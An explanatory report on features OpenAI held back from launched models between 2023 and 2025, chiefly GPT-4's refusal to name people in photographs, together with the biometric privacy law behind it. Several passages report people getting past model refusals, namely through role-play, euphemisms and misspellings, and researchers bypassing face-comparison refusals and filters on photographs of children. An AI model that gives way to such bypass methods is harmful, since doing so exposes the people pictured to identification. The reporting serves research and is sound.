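# Features OpenAI held back from its launched models, 2023 to 2025

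## How can a developer hold back one feature of a model it has launched?

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, launched several artificial intelligence models while holding back some of their features. A held-back feature is an ability that a launched model has, or that its maker has shown, but that users or developers cannot yet use. OpenAI did not let GPT-4 with vision, a version of GPT-4 that takes images as input, name the people in photographs. It presented GPT-4o in May 2024 as one model for text, sound and images, but first released it to the public without the ability to produce speech or images. The deep research model, which searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds, became available to ChatGPT subscribers in February 2025 but to outside developers only in June. OpenAI gave reasons ranging from privacy to server capacity, and later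 withdrew one of those reasons.

### Model, product and API

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, which the developer sets by training. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 with vision to predict the next word across a large body of text and images, most of it from the internet, according to the company's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). It then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer human raters prefer. The developer does not select individual abilities in the first stage, so a model can learn to recognise some faces without the developer setting out to teach it. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 could recognise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because the training data held many pictures of him, but did not recognise people with few pictures online.

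ChatGPT is a product built around OpenAI's models, with its own buttons, accounts, usage limits and filters. The other main way to use the models is the API (application programming interface), which developers use to build a model into their own software. OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to its API in June 2020, more than two years before it launched ChatGPT.

On any given day, ChatGPT and the API may offer different features, and neither may offer everything the model can do. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement of 13 May 2024, described a model that takes in text, audio, images and video and produces text, audio and images. These kinds of input and output are called modalities. That day OpenAI released only text and image input, with text output. Two days later, the programmer Simon Willison warned in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features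 yet* (2024) that subscribers could select GPT-4o, press the headphones icon and still get the old voice feature, which used three separate models to transcribe speech, write a reply and read it aloud. On 16 May OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app explaining that the new voice mode was still to come.

### Where a developer can block an ability

A developer can restrict a feature at several points between the trained model and the user's screen. OpenAI and its partners used at least seven, often in combination. None of these restrictions removes the ability from the model, but some take much more work to lift than others.

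A developer can use a filter to hide part of the input. Be My Eyes, which makes an app for blind and low-vision people, told its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that OpenAI's system might blur the faces in their photographs. Microsoft put a similar blurring tool in front of its Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, according to ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities*. The model cannot describe a face that never reaches it, but it keeps everything it learned about faces, so removing the filter restores the ability at once.

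In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself, after the main training run, to decline certain requests, such as a request to say who is in a photograph. The underlying ability largely survives. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) provides some of the clearest evidence. The company tested the launched model alongside a research-only version that lacked the launch safety training. On long questions about creating biological threats, the research-only version scored above 20% in every category without web browsing, while the launched version reliably refused. Outside testers also got past some of the launched model's refusals on other subjects with role-play, euphemisms and deliberate misspellings, which could not have worked if the training had erased the knowledge. Because refusal training changes the model's weights, the developer has to train the model again or substitute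 another version to lift a refusal, which takes longer than switching off a filter.

An output classifier is a separate program that checks what the model produces and blocks whatever breaks a rule. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes one that compares the model's voice with the approved voice as the audio streams, and stops the output if they do not match. The developer can loosen or remove such a program without changing the model.

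That classifier enforced another kind of limit, a short list of preset options. The kind of voice generation GPT-4o could do includes copying a voice from a short recording, and in rare cases during testing the model began imitating the tester's voice. OpenAI nevertheless let users choose only from a few voices it had made with voice actors. A developer can loosen a limit like this gradually. OpenAI's *Changelog*, its list of changes to the API, lists five more voices on 30 October 2024 and custom voices for eligible customers in December 2025. Since 16 October 2026, any API customer has been able to create a voice from a written description, though on a much later model than GPT-4o.

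Leaving a whole modality switched off is a blunter method. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included sample pictures made by the model, but users could not generate any themselves. This method is also the hardest to judge from outside, because there are no refusals or filters to test. Only the developer knows how well the ability works, or whether the deployed version still has it. Outside testers tried versions of GPT-4o in four rounds. The versions in the third round produced images, but those in the last, which testers used through the iPhone app's voice mode, produced only audio. Turning a modality on might take one changed setting or months of engineering.

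A developer can also offer a feature through one channel but not another, as OpenAI did with deep research. At first, anyone with the right ChatGPT subscription could put questions to deep research by hand, but developers could not run its models automatically from their own software. When OpenAI added deep research to the API, it told developers in *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* that they were getting the same models as ChatGPT.

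The lightest way to hold back a feature is to limit which accounts can use it. OpenAI first offered deep research to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan. On 25 February 2025 it began extending access to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan, who got ten queries a month compared with 120 for Pro (Willison, 2025). A developer can also restrict access by country, and can lift either restriction without changing the model. Some account restrictions are meant to last. For example, on 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to organisations it had approved.

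Leaving material out of the training data comes closer to actually removing a feature. OpenAI did some of this for GPT-4o, for instance by filtering sexually explicit pictures out of its image data. But the company wrote that filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context, and that most of the effective safeguards come after the main training run. A developer that adds safeguards at that later stage will regularly have a model that can do more than it wants to offer, and will have to decide who gets the withheld features and when.

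### Delays, restrictions and unfinished work

Users can't tell from a feature's absence whether it is late, forbidden or not yet built, and accounts of OpenAI's launches often don't distinguish between these cases.

A developer can delay a feature and promise a later date. On 25 June 2024 OpenAI delayed the first small test of GPT-4o's voice mode by a month and said that full release would follow in the autumn, in a statement that 9to5Google (2024) reproduced. The Decoder pointed out that the exact timing still depended on meeting safety and reliability standards.

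A developer can restrict a feature without saying when the restriction will end. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped "someday" to let blind and low-vision people identify others in pictures while addressing the concerns about privacy and bias. It gave no timetable or criteria for lifting the restriction.

When a feature is missing because it does not yet work well enough to release, its absence is not evidence of restraint. When OpenAI postponed the voice mode, for example, it was still developing video and screen sharing, which it planned to release separately. A polished demonstration does not prove that a feature is finished, because a developer can choose its best examples, and a feature that works on stage may fail when millions of people use it at once.

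Real cases combine different reasons for holding a feature back. In May 2024 OpenAI gave a single explanation for withholding both speech and images, saying it still had to work on technical infrastructure, usability and safety over "the upcoming weeks and months". This combined a loose timeline, an admission of unfinished work and a safety reason, without indicating how much each mattered. The explanation therefore fits a cautious company holding back a working product and an ordinary company that had announced a product early equally well.

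### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. It releases systems in steps, watches how people use them and applies what it learns to the next release. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI post from early 2025, explains the approach most fully. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do cognitive work as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. It therefore thought it made sense to treat each existing system with more caution than its power seemed to warrant, and it says this is why it initially decided not to release GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one in real use, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release is also meant to give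 society time to adapt.

OpenAI wrote in the policy that if a model's risks ever outweighed its benefits, it might confine the model to a restricted setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools made with the model instead of the model itself. The post treats these as measures for some future system, but OpenAI had been using milder forms of them since at least 2023. Be My Eyes began testing GPT-4 with vision that March with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people, and had 16,000 testers by September. More than a thousand other early users tried the model over three months, and OpenAI studied a sample of their requests to see how often people wanted it to identify someone.

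Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post tilts the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported in March of that year. The text of the policy does not really answer this objection about the burden of proof. Iterative deployment favours small steps, but the policy does not specify how large a step may be or what evidence should stop one. Nearly any staged launch therefore qualifies as iterative deployment, even if the company staged it only because it lacked servers.

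### System cards, red teaming and risk levels

Much of what outsiders know about held-back features comes from system cards, the documents in which OpenAI reports a model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI does not always publish the card at launch; GPT-4o's appeared on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the model. A large part of the evidence in these cards comes from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave before release. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages, from early March to late June 2024. Their work on speech continued for more than a month after the text version's public release.

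OpenAI also rates its models for severe risks under the Preparedness Framework, a written policy that OpenAI (2025) dates to December 2023. The ratings are low, medium, high or critical, and they affect whether OpenAI may deploy a model. When GPT-4o and deep research launched, the ratings covered four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's capacity to improve itself. A model's overall rating is its highest rating in any area. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. GPT-4o received a medium rating overall because of persuasion alone, and deep research received a medium rating in all four areas. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, a change that some critics singled out, according to Fortune (2025).

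### The four cases

The system card originally linked OpenAI's decision to keep deep research out of the API with the company's research on persuasion. OpenAI then said that the wording was incorrect and that the two were separate, according to an update to TechCrunch's story, and it changed the card.

Retiring a model is different from holding back one of its features. OpenAI regularly shuts down old models and points developers to newer ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 July 2026 as the day the deep research models left the API. OpenAI will shut down the last general GPT-4o versions there on 14 January 2027.

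| Feature | First shown | What OpenAI withheld | Means | Reason OpenAI stated | Release or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming people in photographs (GPT-4 with vision) | March 2023, to early testers | Identifying a person from a picture | Refusal training; blurred faces during testing | Privacy, the laws that govern it, and possible bias | Restriction in place at the wider launch in September 2023, with no end date |
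| Real-time speech (GPT-4o) | 13 May 2024 | Spoken conversation with the model itself | Modality switched off, then a small test group; preset voices and an output classifier | Better refusal of certain content, user experience, and capacity for millions of users | Limited test in ChatGPT under way by 8 August 2024; API on 1 October 2024 |
| Native image output (GPT-4o) | 13 May 2024 | Pictures made by the language model itself | Modality switched off | Infrastructure, usability and safety work still to do | ChatGPT in March 2025; API on 23 April 2025, through the model gpt-image-1 |
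| Developer access to deep research | February 2025, in ChatGPT | Use through the API | One channel open, the other closed | OpenAI withdrew the wording that had pointed to persuasion | API on 24 June 2025; those models shut down on 23 July 2026 |

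## Why did OpenAI stop GPT-4 from naming people in photographs?

When OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers upload pictures in September 2023, it limited what the model would tell them about people. The company said in its launch post, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), that it did this because ChatGPT "is not always accurate" and because systems like it should respect people's privacy. Two months earlier, New York Times reporters had suggested another possible reason, the risk of breaking biometric privacy laws. OpenAI's system card mentions privacy law only in passing.

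### From announcement to release

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 as a model that accepts text and images and answers in text. That day it released only text input, through ChatGPT's paid plan and a waiting list for developers. OpenAI wrote that image input was "still a research preview and not publicly available". It was preparing the feature with a single partner, Be My Eyes. A small group of Be My Eyes employees had been testing an assistant since early February, according to OpenAI's page on the partnership, *Be My Eyes*. Blind and low-vision users began testing it in March.

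OpenAI was already worried about faces. On launch day, its president, Greg Brockman, told TechCrunch that the company still had to work through "policy issues like facial recognition and how to treat images of people", and that the wider release would be "slow and intentional" (the interview also appeared as LBCI's *Interview with OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, 2023). OpenAI had taken a similar path with its image generator DALL-E 2, where it first stopped customers from uploading faces to edit and later allowed it, citing upgrades to its safety system. Faces may not have been the only cause of the delay in 2023, because OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" even while it served only text.

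Jonathan Mosen, a blind businessman in New Zealand, was one of the early testers. He used the app to tell shampoo from conditioner in a hotel bathroom, and to learn that a woman in a social media picture was taking a selfie in a full-length mirror. Then the app stopped giving him information about faces, with a message that they had been obscured for privacy reasons. Mosen was disappointed, according to a July 2023 New York Times article reprinted in Deccan Herald. The app still described people's surroundings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*.

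Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had access to the same technology. Some early users who uploaded pictures to its Bing chatbot got a notice that "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat". That same month Microsoft opened image upload to consumers generally, according to its announcement, *Bing Chat Enterprise announced, multimodal Visual Search rolling out to Bing Chat* (2023). The feature ran on GPT-4, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft unveils Bing Chat Enterprise and Multimodal Visual Search with GPT-4 model* (2023). The public could therefore show pictures to GPT-4 about two months before OpenAI offered this widely in ChatGPT.

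Blurring faces was a crude safeguard. Microsoft later explained that even with the face hidden, the chatbot might identify a famous basketball player from the number and colour of the jersey and the hoop in the background. Blurring also hides much more than a person's identity. Microsoft's Azure cloud service was still blurring faces in May 2025, when a user asked about it in *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred* (De Angeli, 2025). A Microsoft support moderator replied that the blurring also kept the model from describing facial expressions.

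On 18 September 2023, Be My Eyes told its users that it was seeking basic descriptions of faces and people, not identification. It warned that photographs of people might sometimes fail to process while it worked on the problem with OpenAI.

A week later, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4 with vision and began a two-week rollout to ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise customers. In the card, OpenAI described a model that refuses certain questions about people and did not mention blurring. The company was also designing a way for the Be My Eyes app to describe faces without naming anyone.

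### The reasons OpenAI gave, and the one reporters added

Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in July that the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, according to the article in Deccan Herald. It was much less comprehensive than Clearview AI and PimEyes, tools built to find faces on the internet. She did not consider the ability "unexpected", given the training data.

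Much of what she said about the risk was about mistakes. She said the model might make up a name for a person pictured who was "on the threshold of being famous", or confuse one well-known technology executive with another. The Times also reported that OpenAI worried the model might say inappropriate things about faces, such as comments on a person's gender or emotional state.

Agarwal also said that OpenAI wanted to hear from the public, and that if people wanted none of this, the company would be "very on board with" that. But she pointed out that software for recognising celebrities already existed, including a tool from Google. Google let well-known people opt out. In July, OpenAI had not settled on a complete ban and was still considering Google's approach, which would mean naming famous people unless they objected.

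The reporters, rather than Agarwal, added that a public release would push the boundaries of what American technology companies generally considered acceptable. They wrote that it could also cause legal trouble in places such as Illinois and Europe, where companies need people's consent to use biometric information.

Be My Eyes came closer to confirming that the law played a part. In its September post, the company wrote that identification "raises a lot of very complicated legal issues", and that it and OpenAI both had to follow an emerging patchwork of national and international laws. OpenAI's card refers only briefly to "privacy considerations and the laws that govern them" and names no law. This is reasonable evidence that the law was a factor, but it doesn't show how large a factor.

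### What the law requires for a faceprint

A faceprint is a set of numbers that a program computes from a face to recognise that face in other pictures. Apple's Photos app makes faceprints of 128 numbers, according to Rijo (2026) in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*.

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers any "scan of hand or face geometry", along with fingerprints, voiceprints and eye scans. Before a private company collects such a scan, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The company may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, and it must publish a schedule for destroying it no later than three years after the person's last interaction with the company.

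People can sue over violations without waiting for a regulator. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if higher, plus legal fees. At the lower rate, a company that scanned 100,000 people's faces without permission could owe $100 million. The risk was less predictable in 2023, when OpenAI was deciding, because the Act did not yet limit each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. The legislature added that limit in August 2024, and a federal appeals court has since applied it retroactively, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

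The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification (reproduced by the Irish parliament in Oireachtas, 2018). Under *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, companies may not process such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as that person's explicit consent for one or more stated purposes.

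Neither law bars a program from analysing an ordinary photograph of a person. The Illinois Act excludes photographs, as well as physical descriptions such as height and hair colour. Under the GDPR recital quoted in PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. Be My Eyes' distinction between describing people and identifying them therefore has some basis in both laws.

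Consent is the main difficulty for a chatbot. Both laws require it from the person whose face the company processes, who is often not the user. A user who photographs a stranger on a train can't consent for the stranger, and OpenAI would have no practical way to ask, since it would first have to identify the stranger. A consent box for ChatGPT users would work only for pictures of themselves.

It is less clear whether GPT-4 makes faceprints. The model turns every picture into numbers, but it can recognise a celebrity without looking up the face in a separate database. OpenAI could argue that it never scans anyone's face geometry in the sense of the Illinois Act. A plaintiff could reply that the model can't tell one face from another without capturing that geometry in some form.

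A proposed class action in Illinois alleges that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, illegally collects and stores biometric data from photographs that users upload for editing, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*.

The choice of safeguard may also matter legally. Article 9 restricts biometric processing done to identify someone, so a company whose model refuses to identify people has a better argument that it is not doing such processing. The Illinois rule applies as soon as a company collects a scan of face geometry, regardless of the model's output, so blurring the face first gives a stronger defence there. The moderator who answered De Angeli said that blurring helps Microsoft comply with privacy regulations.

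### What the launched model refused to do

For its own launch, OpenAI relied on the model refusing requests to identify a person in a picture or to judge whether two pictures showed the same person. Without the second refusal, a user could have identified a stranger by asking the model to compare the stranger's picture with a labelled photograph.

It also refused most questions about sensitive traits such as age and race, and requests for ungrounded inferences, meaning conclusions about a person that the picture does not support. OpenAI's examples included "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" Early versions often produced stereotypes when red teamers asked them to choose between options and explain the choice. When asked to advise a woman in a picture, one early version focused on her weight and body positivity.

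To train the model to refuse ungrounded inferences, OpenAI collected examples from its red teamers and had people review them before adding them to the training data. One example paired a photograph of a person and the question "What is this person's personality type?" with the desired answer, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." OpenAI described its training for identity requests in much less detail, so outsiders know more about the results of that training than about how it was done.

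OpenAI called the refusal of ungrounded inferences "a conservative approach", and it was similarly cautious about sensitive traits. It tested how well the model recognised gender, race and age in public collections of face photographs, and found similar accuracy across groups. It still added refusals for most requests to identify these traits, because a tool that is equally accurate across groups can harm some more than others once people start using it.

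OpenAI did not block every ability that was unreliable or raised privacy concerns. Medically trained testers found that the model could answer the same question about a medical image correctly one time and wrongly the next. OpenAI wrote that the model was not fit for any medical function, but the card describes no general refusal of medical images. The model could also work out where a photograph was taken, which might expose someone who did not want to be found. OpenAI observed that the model could generally narrow the location no further than a city, and the card describes no refusal of these requests either.

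Naming a face combined both problems and could also bring OpenAI under biometric data laws. Legal risk may therefore have helped turn a warning into a refusal. This is an inference from what OpenAI did and did not block, because the company did not rank its reasons in the system card or the launch post.

### How OpenAI tested the refusals

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could identify celebrities, politicians, and private and semi-private individuals from photographs. The celebrity photographs came from two public collections, CelebA and Celebrity Faces in the Wild. The politicians were members of Congress, and the private and semi-private individuals were employees.

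OpenAI reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of identification requests, and could bring its accuracy at picking the right answer from five options down to 0%. The model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences. Only half of those refusals had the short, plain form OpenAI wanted, though that was up from 7.5% before the additional training.

With five options, a model that recognised nobody but always picked one would be right about 20% of the time by chance. A score of 0% therefore suggests that the model was refusing to answer, and can't by itself show that it had forgotten the faces. The figure may also be rounded. A model that refused 98% of requests and guessed at random on the other 2% would score 0.4%, which rounds to zero.

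The employee photographs are a weak test of the safeguard. Agarwal had said in July that the model could recognise Sam Altman but not other OpenAI employees. A model that can't recognise a face can't name the person, with or without refusal training. The photographs of celebrities and politicians are more useful evidence because the model was more likely to recognise them. OpenAI did not publish separate refusal rates for the different groups, or the number of photographs it used.

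A chart in the card's appendix shows that OpenAI measured the model's ability to identify people as well as its refusals to do so. In one setting, the model saw a reference image of a person and had to find that person among one or more pictures. In the other, it had to name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture. The caption describes the results as the model's ability to "correctly distinguish the identity of individuals", while the card's main text gives its accuracy as 0%.

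The two results are compatible if the chart shows what the model can do when it answers and the 0% shows what it does when the safeguard applies. The caption does not specify which version OpenAI tested, so the chart alone can't prove that the launched model kept the ability in full. However, OpenAI wrote that it could "steer" the model to refuse and did not report removing information about faces from the model, which suggests that the ability remained.

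### What a 98% refusal rate means in practice

By September 2023, Be My Eyes testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those requests asked for a name. In a sample of requests from the wider test in July and August, OpenAI found that 20% asked for general explanations or descriptions, but that category included "what" and "where" questions as well as "who is this?"

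Suppose that 1% of the 25,000 daily requests asked for a name:

- Requests for a name: 25,000 × 0.01 = 250 a day.
- Requests the model refuses at a rate of 98%: 250 × 0.98 = 245.
- Requests that get past the refusal: 250 − 245 = 5 a day, or about 1,800 a year.

OpenAI reported a refusal rate above 98%, so five a day would be slightly too high if real requests resembled the test questions. But the calculation covers only one app, which was still in testing. A service that handled 10 million pictures a day, with the same share of requests for names, would let through 2,000 of those requests a day.

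The refusal rate doesn't show whether the model names the right person, names the wrong person or gives a vague answer in those five cases. If its accuracy really is 0%, none of the five users learns who is in the picture, although some may get a false name. If the model is right whenever it answers, it exposes five people a day, even though the refusal rate is the same.

Accuracy alone doesn't measure how often a model gives false names. A model that never refused and always gave a wrong name would also score 0%. It would reveal nobody's identity, but it would attach false names to 250 pictures a day. Agarwal had warned about this kind of mistake, which could do real damage if the picture showed, say, a crime suspect. OpenAI therefore needed both a high refusal rate to prevent false names and low accuracy to protect people's identities.

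A determined user can also ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 34 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, while a clever wording may work repeatedly. The published rate describes individual requests in OpenAI's own tests, so it does not measure how well the safeguard holds up against someone who keeps trying.

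### What OpenAI left undecided

OpenAI described its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect" and said that it wanted to make them more precise. It also planned to consult the public on whether a model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing from their pictures, whether it should be allowed to infer gender, race or emotions from images of people, and whether people with visual impairments should get special consideration for the sake of accessibility.

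Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, died in 1954, and captioned photographs of him are easy to find, so the privacy argument against naming him is about as weak as it could be. OpenAI still treated his case as unsettled, which shows how far it was from a general rule about whom the model could name.

An exception for famous people would also be hard to apply. The model would first have to recognise the face and then judge whether the person was famous enough. If it got the first step wrong, it could give a private person a public figure's name. Agarwal had said in July that the model might invent names for people who were almost famous. The opt-out OpenAI was considering would have let celebrities remove themselves, but it would have done little for a stranger the model mistook for one.

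## Did the block on naming faces last, and what did it cost?

Blind and low-vision people had the most to lose from OpenAI's caution about faces. In April 2025, the company was still training its models not to name people in pictures. By then, outside researchers had got ChatGPT's models to compare faces and estimate ages.

### What blind users lost

Testers of the Be My Eyes app repeatedly asked to know what people looked like, including themselves, people they met and people in social media posts. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 system card that a sighted person can learn this by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester wrote that getting descriptions of relatives, including some who had died, "was incredible".

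Be My Eyes wrote in September 2023 that when its app blurred faces or left them out of descriptions, users found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. They also missed details in entertainment and the media. Testers said this widened the cultural gaps they wanted to close.

Be My Eyes had asked only for descriptions, not names, and OpenAI set out to give the app exactly that.

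That compromise met only part of the need. A blind person at a party may want to know which friend has just walked in, and "a woman with short grey hair" doesn't help much if they have never seen the friend. Users could switch from the AI to a human volunteer, who could describe a face that the software had obscured, but then they had to show their family photographs to a stranger.

### Equal access and the person in the picture

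The case for letting blind people use an app to identify others rests on equality. A sighted wedding guest recognises cousins across the room without asking their permission, and nobody considers this an invasion of privacy. A blind guest who did the same with an app would learn only what the other guests already knew. Without the app, that guest has to wait for people to introduce themselves or keep asking a companion. On this view, the block protects no secrets and leaves blind people knowing less than everyone around them.

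The people in the pictures have a strong case too. Sighted people recognise only those they have met or seen before, whereas software can recognise strangers. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*, published in the week OpenAI released the feature, gives the example of a woman in a bar who declines to give a man her number. In the past he would have had no way to trace her, but with a face search app he could photograph her and turn up at her home or workplace the next day. An exception for blind users would be hard to confine to them, since a stalker would have good reason to lie about being blind.

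The model's mistakes are also a reason for caution about naming faces. One Be My Eyes tester complained that it had "very confidently" reported an item that wasn't on a menu. A blind user is less likely to catch a wrong name than a sighted user, who may notice that it doesn't fit the face.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the rules should differ for people the user already knows. Understanding AI proposed a law against using face recognition to identify total strangers, with an exception for people the user knows. Google Photos already works roughly this way, because it recognises faces only within one user's library. A reader suggested a technical version of the rule, in which software could match faces against pictures the user supplied but not against a collection that came with the app. A blind user could then store labelled photographs of friends, who can consent in a way that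 a passer-by can't.

OpenAI's 2023 block also stopped the model from comparing two faces. This closed a loophole for stalkers but ruled out the easiest version of the feature to defend.

### Outside tests of faces, ages and gender

Researchers soon found that GPT-4 could compare faces fairly well. *How Good is ChatGPT at Face Biometrics?* (DeAndres-Tame, Tolosana and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 1,000 pairs of pictures from each of seven public collections, asking whether each pair showed the same person. The model refused some versions of the question, but the researchers got past the refusals. They ran the same comparisons on specialist face recognition programs, including AdaFace.

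| Kind of picture | GPT-4, correct answers | AdaFace, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good quality, similar poses | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| Outdoor surveillance from about 50 metres | 79.2% | 98.8% |
| Very low resolution (about 20 by 16 pixels) | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| Balanced across ethnic groups and genders | 76.9% | 98.7% |
| Large changes in pose | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| People photographed at different ages | 77.3% | 97.0% |
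| Faces partly hidden by sunglasses or masks | 76.0% | 92.2% |
| Average | 80.2% | 95.8% |

GPT-4 came close to the specialist program only on good photographs, and its accuracy ranged from 84% for white women to 65% for Indian women. OpenAI had previously found gender and age bias in CLIP, an earlier vision model, according to Biometric Update. A tool like this would be a poor way to pick out a suspect from security footage. The whole experiment cost only $124.31, and it took 30 days partly because OpenAI limited daily requests.

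DeAndres-Tame and colleagues had also planned to test Google's Bard chatbot. They dropped it partly because it answered every picture of a face by saying that it couldn't help with images of people yet. Google's restriction was cruder than OpenAI's and, in this small trial, harder to bypass.

These tests show that researchers who kept trying got past one part of OpenAI's 2023 block, the refusal to compare two pictures. The tests measured whether the model could match two faces, so they don't show that it would name anyone.

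The refusals about sensitive traits were also weak. On 1,000 faces from one collection, GPT-4 got gender right 94% of the time, ethnicity 88% and age group 73%. It did slightly better on ethnicity and age than FairFace, a program built for such tasks. Hassanpour and colleagues reported similar abilities in a conference paper, *ChatGPT and biometrics* (2024). In their tests GPT-4 got gender right for all 5,400 images in a balanced set and chose the correct age range 74.25% of the time, according to The Decoder.

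Later work tested GPT-4o. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) describes a system built on GPT-4o that can pick out one person in a group picture, such as the one wearing a head scarf, and give that person's race, gender, age group and emotion. The researchers chose GPT-4o because it had done well on race, gender and age group in their earlier tests, and they evaluated the system on 1,790 images of four people each. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Jain, Chandaliya and Sharma tested GPT-4o on pictures of children, including a set aged 6 to 17. They got past the model's safety filters. Its age estimates were off by an average of 1.8 years, and it scored over 85% on matching identity.

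*FaceXBench* (2025), however, found that GPT-4o and similar models struggled with basic questions about faces. In one example, GPT-4o was asked which of two people was most likely in their twenties and answered "neither" when the correct answer was "both". The researchers chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

The models' explanations don't reliably show how they recognise faces. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o's reasons for judging two faces the same or different generally agreed well with human analysis. But when the question mentioned the face-recognition program AdaFace, GPT-4o often used that program's vocabulary, including "face-print" geometry. A plaintiff couldn't rely on the model's own account to prove that it makes faceprints, which Illinois law regulates.

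### How the rule changed after 2023

OpenAI kept the block when it moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* that it had trained these models to refuse to identify a person from an image. On ordinary requests, o3, o4-mini and the older o1 all scored a perfect 1. On adversarial requests, which try to get past the refusals, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77.

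If the scores are the share of requests each model handled correctly, o1, which was already in public use, failed on nearly a quarter of the adversarial ones. The 2023 card gave a single refusal rate of more than 98% and did not separate ordinary requests from adversarial ones, so it isn't possible to tell whether the safeguard had improved by 2025. The 2025 figures do suggest that a safeguard with a high overall rate can be much weaker against people who are trying to break it.

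Three months later OpenAI introduced a new set of image tests. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported results for hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but the set had no category for identifying people. OpenAI used the same tests for GPT-5.1 and, in September 2026, for the much more capable GPT-6 Astra, so the vision section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no score for requests to name a public figure or a private person. Outsiders therefore have less evidence about the current models than they had about o3, though the missing score doesn't mean OpenAI has dropped the block.

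OpenAI had also changed its general approach to refusals. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes safe-completions, a method that trains a model to give as much help as the safety rules allow instead of simply answering or refusing. A model trained this way might describe the clothes and setting in a photograph of a stranger but leave out the name. This application to faces is a guess, because OpenAI explained the method with examples from biology and cybersecurity.

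The rules for users changed too. A copy of OpenAI's usage policies saved in January 2025 told developers not to compromise other people's privacy, including by using biometric systems for identification. By July 2026 the policies had a more detailed list, according to ConductAtlas, which keeps records of companies' terms. They prohibited:

- face recognition databases built without the consent of the people in them
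- real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces
- classifying people by their biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes

Several of these phrases closely follow the EU's AI Act, which bans some of the same practices. The list's restrictions depend mainly on consent and the type of use, and do not distinguish famous people from private ones. They also don't clearly cover someone who asks ChatGPT to name the actor in a film still. These usage rules for users are separate from the refusal training that affects how the model responds to a request.

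The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, lists among its aims preventing serious harm to users or others and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" (OpenAI, 2025). The second aim fits the suspicion that biometric privacy law helped produce the original block, although it applies to everything the models do. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency, and put more weight on the model's judgement where its instructions don't cover a case. Unlike a flat refusal, that latitude could let a model treat a portrait of Alan Turing differently from a snapshot of a stranger on a train.

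### From a face to a place

OpenAI was much less worried about a related ability, working out where a photograph was taken. In 2023 it was reassured that GPT-4 could not narrow the location much further than the city, but OpenAI had reason to expect later models to do better.

The o3 model can crop and transform images and search the web while it reasons. For example, it could enlarge a street sign and then look up the shop next to it. In the week of o3's release in April 2025, TechCrunch reported that people were using it to identify cities, landmarks and restaurants from small visual clues. OpenAI replied that this ability could help with accessibility, research and emergency response. It also said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images.

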